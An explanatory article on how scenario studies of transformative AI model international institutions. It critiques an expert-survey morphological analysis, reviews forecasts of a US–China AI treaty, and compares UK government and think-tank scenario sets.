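# How scenario studies model the effect of international institutions on transformative AI

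## Scenario studies and what international institutions do

A scenario study describes several possible futures so that analysts can test decisions rather than predict one outcome. In studies of advanced AI, international institutions often differ from one future to another. An international institution here means a treaty, an organisation, a court or a standing arrangement through which states make and apply common rules. In some futures, strong institutions keep rival governments from racing each other to build more powerful systems, while in others the institutions are weak or missing and the race continues.

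### Transformative AI

Many of these studies look ahead to transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term goes back to 2016, when Karnofsky used it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to set out the thinking of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. He wanted a more inclusive term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it need not be generally intelligent. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, gives the example of a narrow system that revolutionises energy production and so ends scarcity.

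The comparison with the industrial revolution is meant literally. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much milder, perhaps because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

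Even so, the definition is somewhat vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes the fair objection that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to bring about change on that scale. Wording matters a great deal in this field. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers that asked about two similar-sounding targets. The researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task, but put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years later.

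Sarma and colleagues also separate three moments that people often conflate: when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when organisations use it widely, and when society measurably changes. After American factories began to electrify, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. AI may move faster, but the distinction still matters for institutions, because a treaty meant to prevent dangerous systems would have to work at the first moment, when outsiders can see the least.

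### Why analysts write scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has used scenarios for decades. The IPCC (2007) defines them as alternative images of how the future might unfold, without ascribed likelihoods. A forecast, by contrast, names the outcome the forecaster considers most likely, or attaches probabilities to several. The IPCC's glossary adds that a scenario rests on a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces, such as prices or the rate of technological change, and the relationships between them.

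The classic texts on scenario planning come from business strategy. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on the method, cites Pierre Wack's 1985 article in the *Harvard Business Review* and Paul Schoemaker's 1995 article in the *Sloan Management Review*. The analyst picks factors that are both important and uncertain, gives them different values, and works out a plausible future for each combination worth studying. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes a set of scenarios that each start from different assumptions, so that decision-makers can see how a choice would fare across a range of futures.

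One reason to study scenarios instead of simply forecasting is that good forecasts usually start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. Transformative AI has no past arrivals to count, and there are no past violations of a treaty capping AI development because no such treaty has been in force. Sarma and colleagues describe the result as a calibration problem. Forecasters can build a track record on short, well-specified questions, but none has one on AGI. An earlier analysis they cite, covering 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, found that experts' dates looked no different from those of laypeople or from predictions that had already failed.

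Defence planners have long faced this difficulty, and they prepare for a war over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on its probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach to AI, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that planning under deep uncertainty has to account for the range of possible futures rather than only the most likely one.

A scenario that carries no probability, however, cannot easily turn out wrong, so a study's rigor has to come from the relationships it assumes. If a study describes one future in which states sign a treaty and another in which they do not, and the first ends better, it need not claim that the treaty is likely. It does claim that things go better if states sign, and that conditional claim can be right or wrong. A government would want to know about that claim, since it could not learn whether signing helps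 from a probability of disaster alone.

### Strategic parameters

*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, uses the term "strategic parameters" for the uncertain factors in an AI scenario. These features of the world largely determine what kind of problem governing advanced AI will be. Technical parameters include how soon advanced systems arrive and how hard they are to make safe. Deployment parameters concern who builds the systems and how the builders are likely to use them. Governance parameters concern when and why attempts to regulate would work, and they include the role of international institutions.

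Studies that list their parameters in a table usually call such a variable a *dimension* and each state it can take a *condition*. International governance might be a dimension with the conditions weak, moderate and strong. Two dimensions with three conditions each give nine combinations, which an analyst can think through by hand, but ten such dimensions give 59,049. Some studies therefore use general morphological analysis, a method that lists the combinations and removes the inconsistent ones.

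A small AI company has to take the strength of international institutions as given, but for the governments of the leading AI states it is partly a choice. A scenario study can therefore treat the same treaty as background for one reader and as a policy option for another. If the treaty is background, the study only has to show that it is plausible, but if it is a policy option, the study needs evidence that it would change outcomes.

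### Coordination, monitoring and enforcement

"Strong international institutions" is a phrase that covers at least three separate capacities, and an institution can have one without the others.

*Coordination* means helping states agree on a common rule or joint course of action. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for air travel. Most of the benefit comes from all states using the same standards, so a state has little reason to cheat.

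*Monitoring*, or verification, means gathering evidence on whether a state keeps an agreement. The standard example is nuclear non-proliferation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains the commitments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep them.

*Enforcement* means penalizing a state or person found to have broken a rule. In aviation, for example, states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. The states impose this penalty themselves, and ICAO's standards are effective partly because its members are willing to turn planes away.

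Monitoring is different from enforcement, though people easily confuse the two because a good inspectorate looks like a strong institution. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats verification as a precondition for timely enforcement. It also notes that an inspection may never find the violation itself, because a state that breaks the rules might refuse to cooperate. The refusal is informative, but somebody must then decide what to do about it, and the inspectors usually cannot. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals that borrow from nuclear governance, the IAEA's past difficulties with enforcement are among the most common criticisms of using it as a model for AI.

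### Four proposed institutions for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known survey of possible AI institutions. Written by a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, it lists eight functions that an international body might perform and groups them into four model organisations. These capacities are spread unevenly across the four organisations, which are sorted by capacity below.

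| Proposed body | Existing models | Coordination | Monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Builds expert consensus on risks and opportunities | No | No |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO, IAEA, Financial Action Task Force | Sets safety standards and helps states apply them | Possibly | No penalties of its own; states could impose them |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), IAEA fuel bank | Develops or buys advanced AI and shares access | No, though others could use its technology to monitor | No, though members could make access conditional |
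| AI Safety Project | CERN, ITER (joint physics laboratories) | Pools researchers and computing for safety work | No | No |

All four institutions would coordinate, but only the Governance Organization might also monitor compliance, which Ho and colleagues consistently treat as a possibility. They describe monitoring schemes that range in intrusiveness. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In a more intrusive scheme, reviewers examine whether a country's regulations meet the standard, as the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. In the most intrusive, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them, roughly as the IAEA visits nuclear sites. It is harder to get states to agree to more intrusive schemes, and Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides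 to be very difficult.

Ho and colleagues give international institutions almost no enforcement role. They place half of their functions under the heading "International Rulemaking and Enforcement", but these are setting standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, none of which is a penalty. Control over chips comes closest, but it would make violations harder to carry out rather than punish them once discovered. Pressure to comply would come from outside the organisation, for instance from states that refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, or that make access to AI systems and computing power conditional on taking part.

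The paper on the four bodies maps options and states that the viability of all four is an open question. Later proposals have also been cautious about monitoring compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts monitoring in the fourth phase of its plan and begins with light checks, such as whether a company notified the authorities before releasing a system. A scenario that simply includes a strong international AI agency may therefore assume powers that the published designs do not include.

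### Compliance and its causes

Even an institution with all three capacities might change nothing, because its members may comply with rules that don't alter what they do. *Compliance* is conduct that matches the rule, and *effectiveness* is the change in conduct that the rule caused. For example, all members would comply with a treaty that forbids them to build cities on the Moon, but the treaty would have no effect because none of them would have built one anyway.

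A rule can be effective through *deterrence*, which is restraint caused by the expected consequences of a violation. Those consequences depend on how likely a potential violator thinks others are to find out, and on what he expects them to do if they do. (This is written as an inequality in mathematical models of AI races.) Deterrence therefore requires both monitoring and enforcement, because nobody is deterred by certain discovery without a penalty, or by a severe penalty that they don't expect to be applied.

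Compliance can also result from a *selection effect*, in which states join mainly the treaties they would have obeyed anyway. Comparing members with non-members then overstates the treaty's effect. Similarly, a landlord who bans smoking in her building may credit the ban when she finds a year later that hardly any of her tenants smoke. But most of them never smoked, and many chose the building because it was smoke-free. The ban affected only the few who would otherwise have smoked indoors.

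Political scientists have argued for thirty years about whether treaties change how states behave. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally keep their treaties but warned that a high rate of compliance often reflects the kind of treaty states choose to write. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether states comply because of the commitment or because of whatever led them to sign. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) replied that a treaty can do both. This must be logically possible, since a state may sign a treaty in order to bind itself. The size of each effect is an empirical question, and Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, argues that researchers cannot infer a causal effect without first accounting for selection.

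### Finding or assumption?

Every scenario study in which strong institutions lead to a better future therefore raises the question of whether it found that institutions improve the outcome or assumed so from the start.

An assumption is acceptable if readers can see it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes substantial political will for cooperation and leaves enforcement out of its scope. The assumption does no harm there, because the paper is about which verification methods are available if states want them. It becomes a problem when someone cites this kind of work as evidence that a treaty would hold, or when a study makes the assumption less visibly. Where a study makes the assumption depends on how it includes the institution, which studies do in four main ways.

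- **As a scored condition.** Experts rate how likely or how dangerous weak, moderate and strong governance would be, and the analyst combines the ratings. The link between institutions and outcomes is then whatever the experts believed when they filled in the form.
- **As a turn in a story.** A written scenario reaches a point where governments sign an agreement, and events go differently from there. The writer decides whether the agreement holds.
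- **As a move by players.** In a simulation game, people acting as governments or companies may propose a treaty, join it or cheat on it. The outcome can surprise the designers, although they have usually settled in advance what an inspection can detect and what a violation costs.
- **As a parameter in an equation.** A mathematical model may include the probability of detection or the size of a penalty, and the modeller derives how rational actors would respond. The derivation can be perfectly sound while the number that goes into it is a guess.

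## Scenario models scored by expert survey

Some scenario studies ask specialists to score international institutions as they would any other uncertain feature of the future. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) did this for advanced AI. All three researchers worked at the National Intelligence University, which educates staff of the US intelligence agencies, and they published the study in the journal *Futures* in August 2023. The paper prints its definitions and average scores, so a reader can trace an assumption about institutions from the survey form to the finished scenarios and redo much of the arithmetic.

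### General morphological analysis

The study uses a variant of general morphological analysis. Analysts compare the conditions two at a time, a step called the *cross-consistency assessment*. If they judge that two conditions cannot occur together, they discard every scenario that contains both.

Judging pairs of conditions takes much less work than judging complete scenarios. Four dimensions with four conditions each produce 256 complete scenarios but only 96 pairs. Kilian and colleagues' 14 dimensions produce 15,116,544 scenarios, too many to read, but a judgment about a single pair can eliminate many of them. For example, an AI arms race is one of four conditions in its dimension, and strong international governance is one of three, so anyone who thought the two incompatible could rule out a twelfth of all the scenarios, or 1,259,712.

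Normally a small group of specialists makes these judgments together. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) describes possible long-run futures of human technology to help astronomers look for signs of technology elsewhere. For that study, a language model supplied arguments, and people then scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency). The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has also used morphological analysis to develop scenarios for governments.

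Kilian and colleagues replaced the small group with an expert survey. They reasoned that one group is enough for an established problem with many experts, but that knowledge of advanced AI is limited and experts on it disagree.

### From the survey form to four futures

Six of the 14 dimensions describe the technology, including how capable AI becomes, how quickly it improves and how widely it spreads. Three describe rivalry and risk, such as whether countries cooperate or race. The other five describe control, including international governance and the safety standards of AI companies. The paper gives a total of 47 conditions, but its results table lists 46, the number that produces 15,116,544 combinations.

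Respondents gave each condition two scores, which the paper reports on a scale from 0 to 1. The likelihood score is how likely they thought the condition was. The impact score is the effect they expected it to have on society and security if it occurred. A high impact score means a harmful effect, because *AI Alternative Futures*, the post that recruited respondents online, asked them to rank conditions from the most beneficial for stability and safety to the most dangerous.

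The study received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. Invitations went to AI companies, universities, research groups on catastrophic risk, defence and intelligence analysts, and online forums about AI safety. The paper describes respondents with only basic knowledge as scoring the conditions "somewhat haphazardly", while those with more experience stayed closer to the average.

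To turn these scores into scenarios, the study averaged the responses for each condition, combined the conditions into pairs, and gave each pair the average of its two members' scores. It then removed inconsistent pairs and sorted the remaining 1,120 into four groups by *k-means clustering*. In this method, the analyst chooses the number of groups, and a program places that many centres among the data points. The program assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, the study matched each condition to one of the four groups and described a future for each group.

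The consistency check seems to have removed only pairs of conditions from the same dimension, such as a slow transition paired with a fast one. The 46 conditions in 14 dimensions form only 981 pairs across dimensions, fewer than the published total of 1,120. But the survey also asked about three unusual routes to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which appear in the paper's network results. Adding them gives 1,119 pairs, one short of that total. If the check worked this way, it kept every pair that a workshop might have debated, such as an arms race with strong international governance, without anyone deciding whether the combination made sense.

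### Weak, moderate and strong governance

Respondents could consult *Definitions for Conditions*, a document that explains each condition in a sentence or two. It defines three levels of international governance, which the survey scored as follows.

| Condition | Core of the definition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Preparation stays the same as today (reactive) or decreases in cooperation" | 0.73 | 0.44 |
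| Moderate | "A strengthening of international norms and consolidation of institutions" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Strong | "International safety regimes established (e.g., IAEA), multilateral agreements, and verification measures" | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Strong governance has one of the lowest impact scores of all 46 conditions, and weak governance has one of the higher ones. But much of this difference comes from how the conditions are defined, so the scores support international institutions less strongly than they appear to.

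"Weak" includes both the status quo and a decline from it, so the score of 0.73 might mean that respondents thought current arrangements were dangerous, or that they found them tolerable and feared losing them. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to build new institutions.

The definition of "weak" also includes possible causes, such as isolationism and race dynamics. But isolation and an arms race are already conditions in another dimension. Respondents who thought about an arms race while scoring weak governance in effect scored the arms race twice.

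"Strong" has the opposite problem, since it assumes that the hard part has succeeded. The definition includes verification measures modelled on the IAEA's nuclear inspections, and it applies them to states "unwilling to sign on to AI safety agreements". This goes well beyond what most designers of AI institutions have proposed. Ho and colleagues treated monitoring as only a possibility even for states that join, and inspectors normally work under agreements that the inspected state has accepted. (How well IAEA inspections have worked is a separate matter with a long record of its own.)

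The survey has no variable for compliance, so respondents could not score a world in which states sign a treaty and cheat, or one in which inspectors report a violation and nobody responds. They also could not say whether the benefit came from the shared rules, the inspections or the international body, because the definition combines all three. The impact score of 0.15 therefore shows that respondents would welcome a working inspection regime, which few people would dispute, but it doesn't measure how likely such a regime is to work once states have founded it.

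The likelihood scores are also hard to interpret. If governance must be weak, moderate or strong, the three probabilities should sum to 1, but 0.44, 0.49 and 0.43 sum to 1.36. The four scores for race dynamics sum to 2.16. Respondents were told to evaluate each condition independently, so nothing forced the numbers to add up. Rescaling the governance scores to sum to 1 gives roughly 32%, 36% and 32%, which is close to the even split expected from someone with no opinion. This could mean that most respondents were unsure, or that confident respondents disagreed and their answers cancelled out.

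### What happens when scores are averaged in pairs

An arms race scored 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood. Averaging these with the scores for weak governance, 0.73 and 0.44, gives the combined scenario an impact of 0.795 and a likelihood of 0.555. With strong governance instead, the impact falls to 0.505 and the likelihood is almost unchanged at 0.55.

These numbers suggest, but do not establish, that strong governance makes an arms race much less dangerous. The same calculation for the other conditions of race dynamics shows why the numbers can't support that conclusion.

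| Race dynamics | Impact with weak governance | Impact with strong governance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Isolation | 0.665 | 0.375 | 0.29 |
| Monopolization by companies | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Arms race | 0.795 | 0.505 | 0.29 |

Strong governance would lower impact by 0.29 whether it is combined with a fast takeoff (a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within days or hours), a slow one, or any other condition outside its own dimension. The reduction is always the same because it is half the difference between 0.73 and 0.15, and the other condition drops out of the subtraction.

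Imagine a survey that scored types of weather and types of rain gear in this way, then averaged the scores to estimate how wet people would get. By that estimate, an umbrella would keep people drier by the same amount in a drizzle and in a hurricane. Respondents might know that a hurricane destroys umbrellas, but they would have no way to record that.

The most serious doubt about AI treaties is that inspections would break down in an arms race, when states have the most to gain from cheating and the least reason to trust each other. A sceptic can hold this view and still accept that inspections would be useful among cooperative states. The claim describes an *interaction*, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. The model averages two separate scores, which leaves out interactions, so it would have shown strong governance helping in an arms race even if every respondent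 had believed it would fail.

Averaging is even less suitable for likelihood. If an arms race and strong governance were independent, the chance of both would be 0.67 × 0.43, or about 0.29, rather than the average of 0.55. If arms races make agreements harder to reach, the chance would be lower still. However the two are related, the chance of both can't exceed 0.43, the chance of the less likely one. The objection still applies if the scores measure plausibility rather than probability, because the study uses them to describe whole futures as likely or unlikely, and adding a condition to a scenario shouldn't make it more plausible.

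These problems carry over to the clustering step, which groups pairs by their scores rather than by whether they belong in the same story. An arms race with strong governance scores 0.505 for impact and 0.55 for likelihood, while monopolization with moderate governance scores 0.525 and 0.56. The program treats these pairs as almost identical, even though one describes militarized rivalry under international inspection and the other a few companies that have outgrown their governments.

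### Where governance stands in the four futures

The four futures differ mainly in how powerful AI becomes, and when.

- In *Balancing Act*, AI stays relatively weak and advanced systems arrive only after about 2062. Countries turn inward, international tensions rise and cooperation declines.
- In *Accelerating Change*, several groups of countries compete while technology companies take power from governments, and advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
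- In *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, capable AI emerges from many simpler systems that communicate with each other, in the same period.
- In *Emergence*, a fast takeoff happens before 2042 in a non-Western state during an arms race.

The narratives describe the state of governance explicitly only in *Accelerating Change*, where it and safety standards are "in positive territory despite the geopolitical environment". The authors call such combinations less intuitive and welcome them because studies of this kind rarely include them. In the other futures, readers have to infer the state of governance from the politics. The retreat from cooperation in *Balancing Act* and the arms race in *Emergence* both fit the definition of "weak", but *Shadow Intelligent Networks* hardly mentions international politics.

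International cooperation gets worse in the future that the authors prefer, and governance improves in a future that they rate as more disruptive. This doesn't show that institutions are useless, since *Balancing Act* is comparatively safe because of its weak AI, and the difference in capability outweighs everything else. Comparing the four futures can't show what institutions contribute, because no two of them differ only in their institutions.

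### Correlations between survey scores

Kilian and colleagues also calculated how the dimensions correlate. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and values closer to −1 mean that one quantity more consistently falls as the other rises. International governance has a correlation of −0.9 with accelerants, which are developments that could suddenly speed up AI, such as an algorithm that makes far better use of existing chips. Its correlation is −0.76 with risk and −0.7 with capability. These correlations alone don't show that governance slows AI down or makes it safer.

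However, the correlations are between survey scores, not events. The study averaged the scores of each dimension's conditions and then correlated these averages. If each dimension had contributed only one average impact and one average likelihood, every correlation would have been exactly 1 or −1, so the calculation presumably ran across individual respondents. In that case, −0.9 means that people who scored accelerants high tended to score governance low. A few respondents with strong general attitudes to AI could produce this pattern even if governance had no effect on anything.

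The meaning of a "low score for governance" isn't clear, because the score averages the likelihoods of weak, moderate and strong governance. If Ann gives weak governance a likelihood of 0.8 and strong governance 0.2, Bob gives the reverse, and they agree about moderate governance, their averages are identical even though they expect opposite futures. A negative correlation between this average and risk therefore cannot show that stronger governance goes with less risk, let alone that it causes less risk. Kilian and colleagues suggest that correlations between conditions show how a change in one could influence another, but the survey included no questions about influence.

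The paper also treats the conditions as a network and uses an algorithm that divides them into two *communities*, or groups of closely linked conditions. One includes weak governance, an arms race, a fast takeoff, falling corporate safety standards, power-seeking AI, and a timeline of under 20 years. The other includes moderate and strong governance, cooperation, development by a coalition of states, and a timeline of over 40 years.

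This grouping at least separates strong governance from an arms race, as a sceptic might expect. But the two communities are nearly a list of bad conditions and a list of good ones. Among the conditions with published scores, all those in the first community have an impact of at least 0.53, and all those in the second have at most 0.56. Weak governance and fast takeoff might be grouped together because respondents believe that one leads to the other, or simply because they consider both dangerous.

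### The authors' defence

Kilian and colleagues acknowledge many of the weaknesses of expert judgment. They note that experts tend to look for evidence that confirms their beliefs and to overrate recent events, and that past predictions about AI have a poor record. They report that some participants objected to dimensions whose conditions were not mutually exclusive. They also think many people skipped the impact survey because it required speculation and value judgments, which policy analysts are used to and scientists are not.

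The recruitment material is franker about the survey's weaknesses. *AI Alternative Futures* describes the impact questions as "especially vague and hard to judge", and in the comments the lead author called the survey "rather ambiguous" and said it had taught him a lot about what not to do. *Please share your perspectives*, another request for participants, calls the impact values "subjective". An earlier version of the form, *Scenario Mapping*, asked respondents to assume for several questions that transformative AI would happen or had already happened. It also said that nobody had used morphological analysis for AI risk before, so some rough edges were to be expected.

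The paper's main defence is that its purpose was to explore rather than predict. It aimed to lay out a wide range of plausible futures and find combinations that others had missed, with expert opinion as a baseline. It argues that leaders can prepare for broad possibilities even when nobody can forecast a specific path.

This is a good defence of the futures as prompts for discussion. A planner who had only imagined AI as a single powerful machine might learn something from *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, wherever the idea came from. It is a weaker defence of the numbers. The authors told respondents to score each condition separately because the study would evaluate the links between conditions later. They then calculated those links from the separate scores, so the study never collected information about how conditions affect each other.

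Asking about every pair of conditions would have been impractical because it would have taken 981 judgments. The survey instead asked for two answers on each of 46 conditions, 92 in total, and some people still found it too long.

### Surveys that ask about relationships

Other designs do collect this information, including *cross-impact balance analysis*, which *Polyscene* describes as an alternative to morphological analysis. Analysts estimate how much each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, then keep only the combinations of states that are consistent with these influences. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) applies the method to Germany's energy transition up to 2050, using AI systems in place of human experts. One of its groups of factors covers international coordination. The panel agrees on a separate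 score for each direction of influence. In a study of AI governance, it could record that an arms race severely hinders a strong inspectorate, while the inspectorate only mildly hinders an arms race.

The full procedure would require 1,962 scores for 46 conditions, two for each pair. But someone interested mainly in institutions could ask about only the most important combinations. Pairing each race dynamics condition with each international governance condition gives 12 pairs, which a respondent could judge in a few minutes.

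Surveys are also more useful when they ask about harm under a clearly described policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts estimated a distribution of severity for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic. One scenario, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, was business as usual, in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures specific to AI. Unlike "weak governance", this scenario does not mix the present with a decline. The experts also considered a scenario with pragmatic mitigations and still judged the remaining risks to be large. These estimates are still opinion, but they address the right question,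 which is how much difference a change in policy would make. The study doesn't isolate the effect of international institutions, but a future survey could do so by adding a scenario in which states sign a treaty with inspections.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, came closer to testing whether institutions would survive a crisis. It asked foreign policy experts which events would make AI governance more coherent or more fragmented by 2035. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment governance. More than 70% thought that a serious AI accident, or a binding international treaty, would make it more coherent. Those who expected conflict to fragment governance believe that institutions depend on the state of great-power rivalry, and Kilian and colleagues'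 averages would not have shown that belief.

### Forecasts of an AI treaty

Forecasters have estimated how likely states are to create strong institutions. Their estimates cover some versions of this question and depend heavily on its wording.

In March 2024, Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers on the accuracy of their forecasts, opened a question on whether the United States and China will be "party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development". In October 2024, the question's page, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, showed a 20% chance by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040. In July 2025, it showed 19%, 30% and 40%. By August 2025, when 140 people had made forecasts, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035.

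A nearly identical question on the same list was whether both countries would *sign* such a treaty, and the probabilities given were 26% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. States often sign treaties they never ratify, so a higher number would make sense. But only two people had answered, so it would be a mistake to read much into the difference.

The estimate of 40% by 2040 looks close to Kilian and colleagues' likelihood of 0.43 for strong governance. But the Metaculus treaty is a much easier target. It needs two particular countries and some provision that controls or monitors AI development, whereas "strong" governance includes multilateral agreements, verification and an international safety body. A probability of 40% for the easier target implies a lower one for the harder target, at least by the same date. (Kilian and colleagues set no deadline for governance, which should push their number up.)

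CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order* has a survey question much closer to strong governance. It asks how likely it is that, by 2035, a multilateral treaty will be in force that places legally binding obligations on its members regarding frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. The treaty must include "a verification or enforcement mechanism beyond voluntary reporting", and the question gives the IAEA's safeguards as a comparison. Respondents choose from five options, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The question avoids several faults of the earlier survey because it sets a date, requires the treaty to be in force and excludes treaties that rely only on states' voluntary reports about themselves. But because of the word "or", a treaty with only inspectors or only penalties would still count.

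CFR reports that more than 80% of the 350 experts surveyed expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. They considered a bilateral agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules. If they are right, a scenario with a universal treaty and a new world agency describes one of the less likely forms of strong governance.

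Forecasters have also considered action by single governments, which requires no agreement with a rival. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 39.9% chance of US restrictions on computing capacity before 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked experts, members of the public and forecasters with strong track records how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model. Many of the survey's questions asked them to consider specific scenarios of AI progress. It would be valuable to ask about treaties in this way, because the pressure for an agreement and the temptation to cheat on it both probably depend on how fast AI improves.

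Even a careful panel's answers can be mistaken for probabilities. A critic in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the survey asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each progress scenario in December 2030 as the best match to reality. A panelist who answers 30% expects three in ten members to choose that scenario, which is different from giving it a 30% chance of being the best match. The critic also objected that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios, and the institute agreed to correct this in a later version of its report.

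## Scenario sets written for governments

Written scenarios can describe what a government department would face with or without a treaty, which a forecast that the treaty is 40% likely does not. Two recent sets treat international institutions differently. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores global cooperation from 1 to 5 in each future. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes its scenarios year by year, including negotiations that succeed, fail or collapse.

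### The two sets and their makers

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, wrote its 2026 scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the government's technology department. These scenarios update a set developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The original team chose five important and uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It used morphological analysis to cut these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 team rewrote all five scenarios, replacing one with a more hopeful future, and made labour displacement a sixth factor.

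Özcan and her co-authors work at the Centre for Future Generations. According to the centre, the team began with 25 factors and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't, giving 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with 20 experts from universities, civil society and government. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each.

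Neither set gives likelihoods. The experts voted for variety among the five British scenarios, so the fact that only one has a high score for cooperation doesn't mean that cooperation has a one-in-five chance.

The two sets are also not fully independent, since at least two people, Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, advised both. The think tank's experts included three from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada and two from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. If the two sets agree about treaties, this may be partly because both drew on advice from the same small community.

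### Cooperation as a score

The ends of the British scale, 1 and 5, are the extremes that the Government Office for Science considered plausible for 2030. At 1, rivalry over powerful and militarised AI leads to fragmentation and conflict. At 5, countries still compete and militarise AI, but they agree on shared governance standards.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Cooperation | International relations in 2030 |
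|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 | The US and China compete and restrict trade, but good cyber defences limit escalation |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 | The world is largely split into US-led and Chinese-led spheres |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 | Allies share safety standards; compliance with wider international rules is partial |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 | Many countries depend on AI from abroad, mostly from two US companies |
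| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 | Rival alliances compete in an arms race as tense as the Cold War |

The top score, 5, describes coordination with hardly any monitoring or enforcement. In *Augmented Growth*, the allies with shared standards include the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Countries struggle to confirm that others are complying and increasingly suspect that some are not. None of the five stories includes a treaty or an inspectorate. A 5 here is therefore closer to what Kilian and colleagues called moderate governance than to their "strong" condition, which included verification.

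Two very different scenarios share the bottom score of 1. *Take-Off* fits the definition of that score well, but the section on cooperation in *Transformation Economy* describes economic dependence and weak bargaining power, with no arms race. The 3 for *Slow Burn* is also odd, because the story mentions no agreement. Relations stay tolerable there because cyber defences are strong enough to stop attacks from escalating.

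The office says it based the scores on the stories. It lowered the cooperation score for *Take-Off* from 2 in the earlier version to 1 because the race was a key theme. The text gives *Augmented Growth* a 5 for cooperation, but the description of its chart puts the score at about 4. Only the two ends of the scale are defined, so a reader can't tell which number is right.

### Whether cooperation makes the good future good

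The summary of *Augmented Growth* credits international standards with keeping AI systems mostly secure. In the full narrative, however, dangerous accidents pushed developers to make progress on technical safety, and accidents and misuse also pushed governments to cooperate. The standards may have helped, but the technical progress might have been enough without them.

*Transformation Economy* is the best available comparison, because AI is equally capable in that scenario. Cooperation is 1 instead of 5, but security is only one point lower, at 4. Technical research has made most systems safe without any international agreement, although serious misuse persists. This fits poorly with the office's own background evidence that, because AI development is global, no country can guarantee security alone.

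The two futures differ much more in what happens to workers. In *Augmented Growth*, people remain involved in most tasks because of law, social preference and a shortage of computing power, and the economy booms. In *Transformation Economy*, firms replace workers and unemployment rises to recession levels. International safety standards have little to do with either result, so cooperation in this set may contribute to security, but it accompanies the prosperity without causing it.

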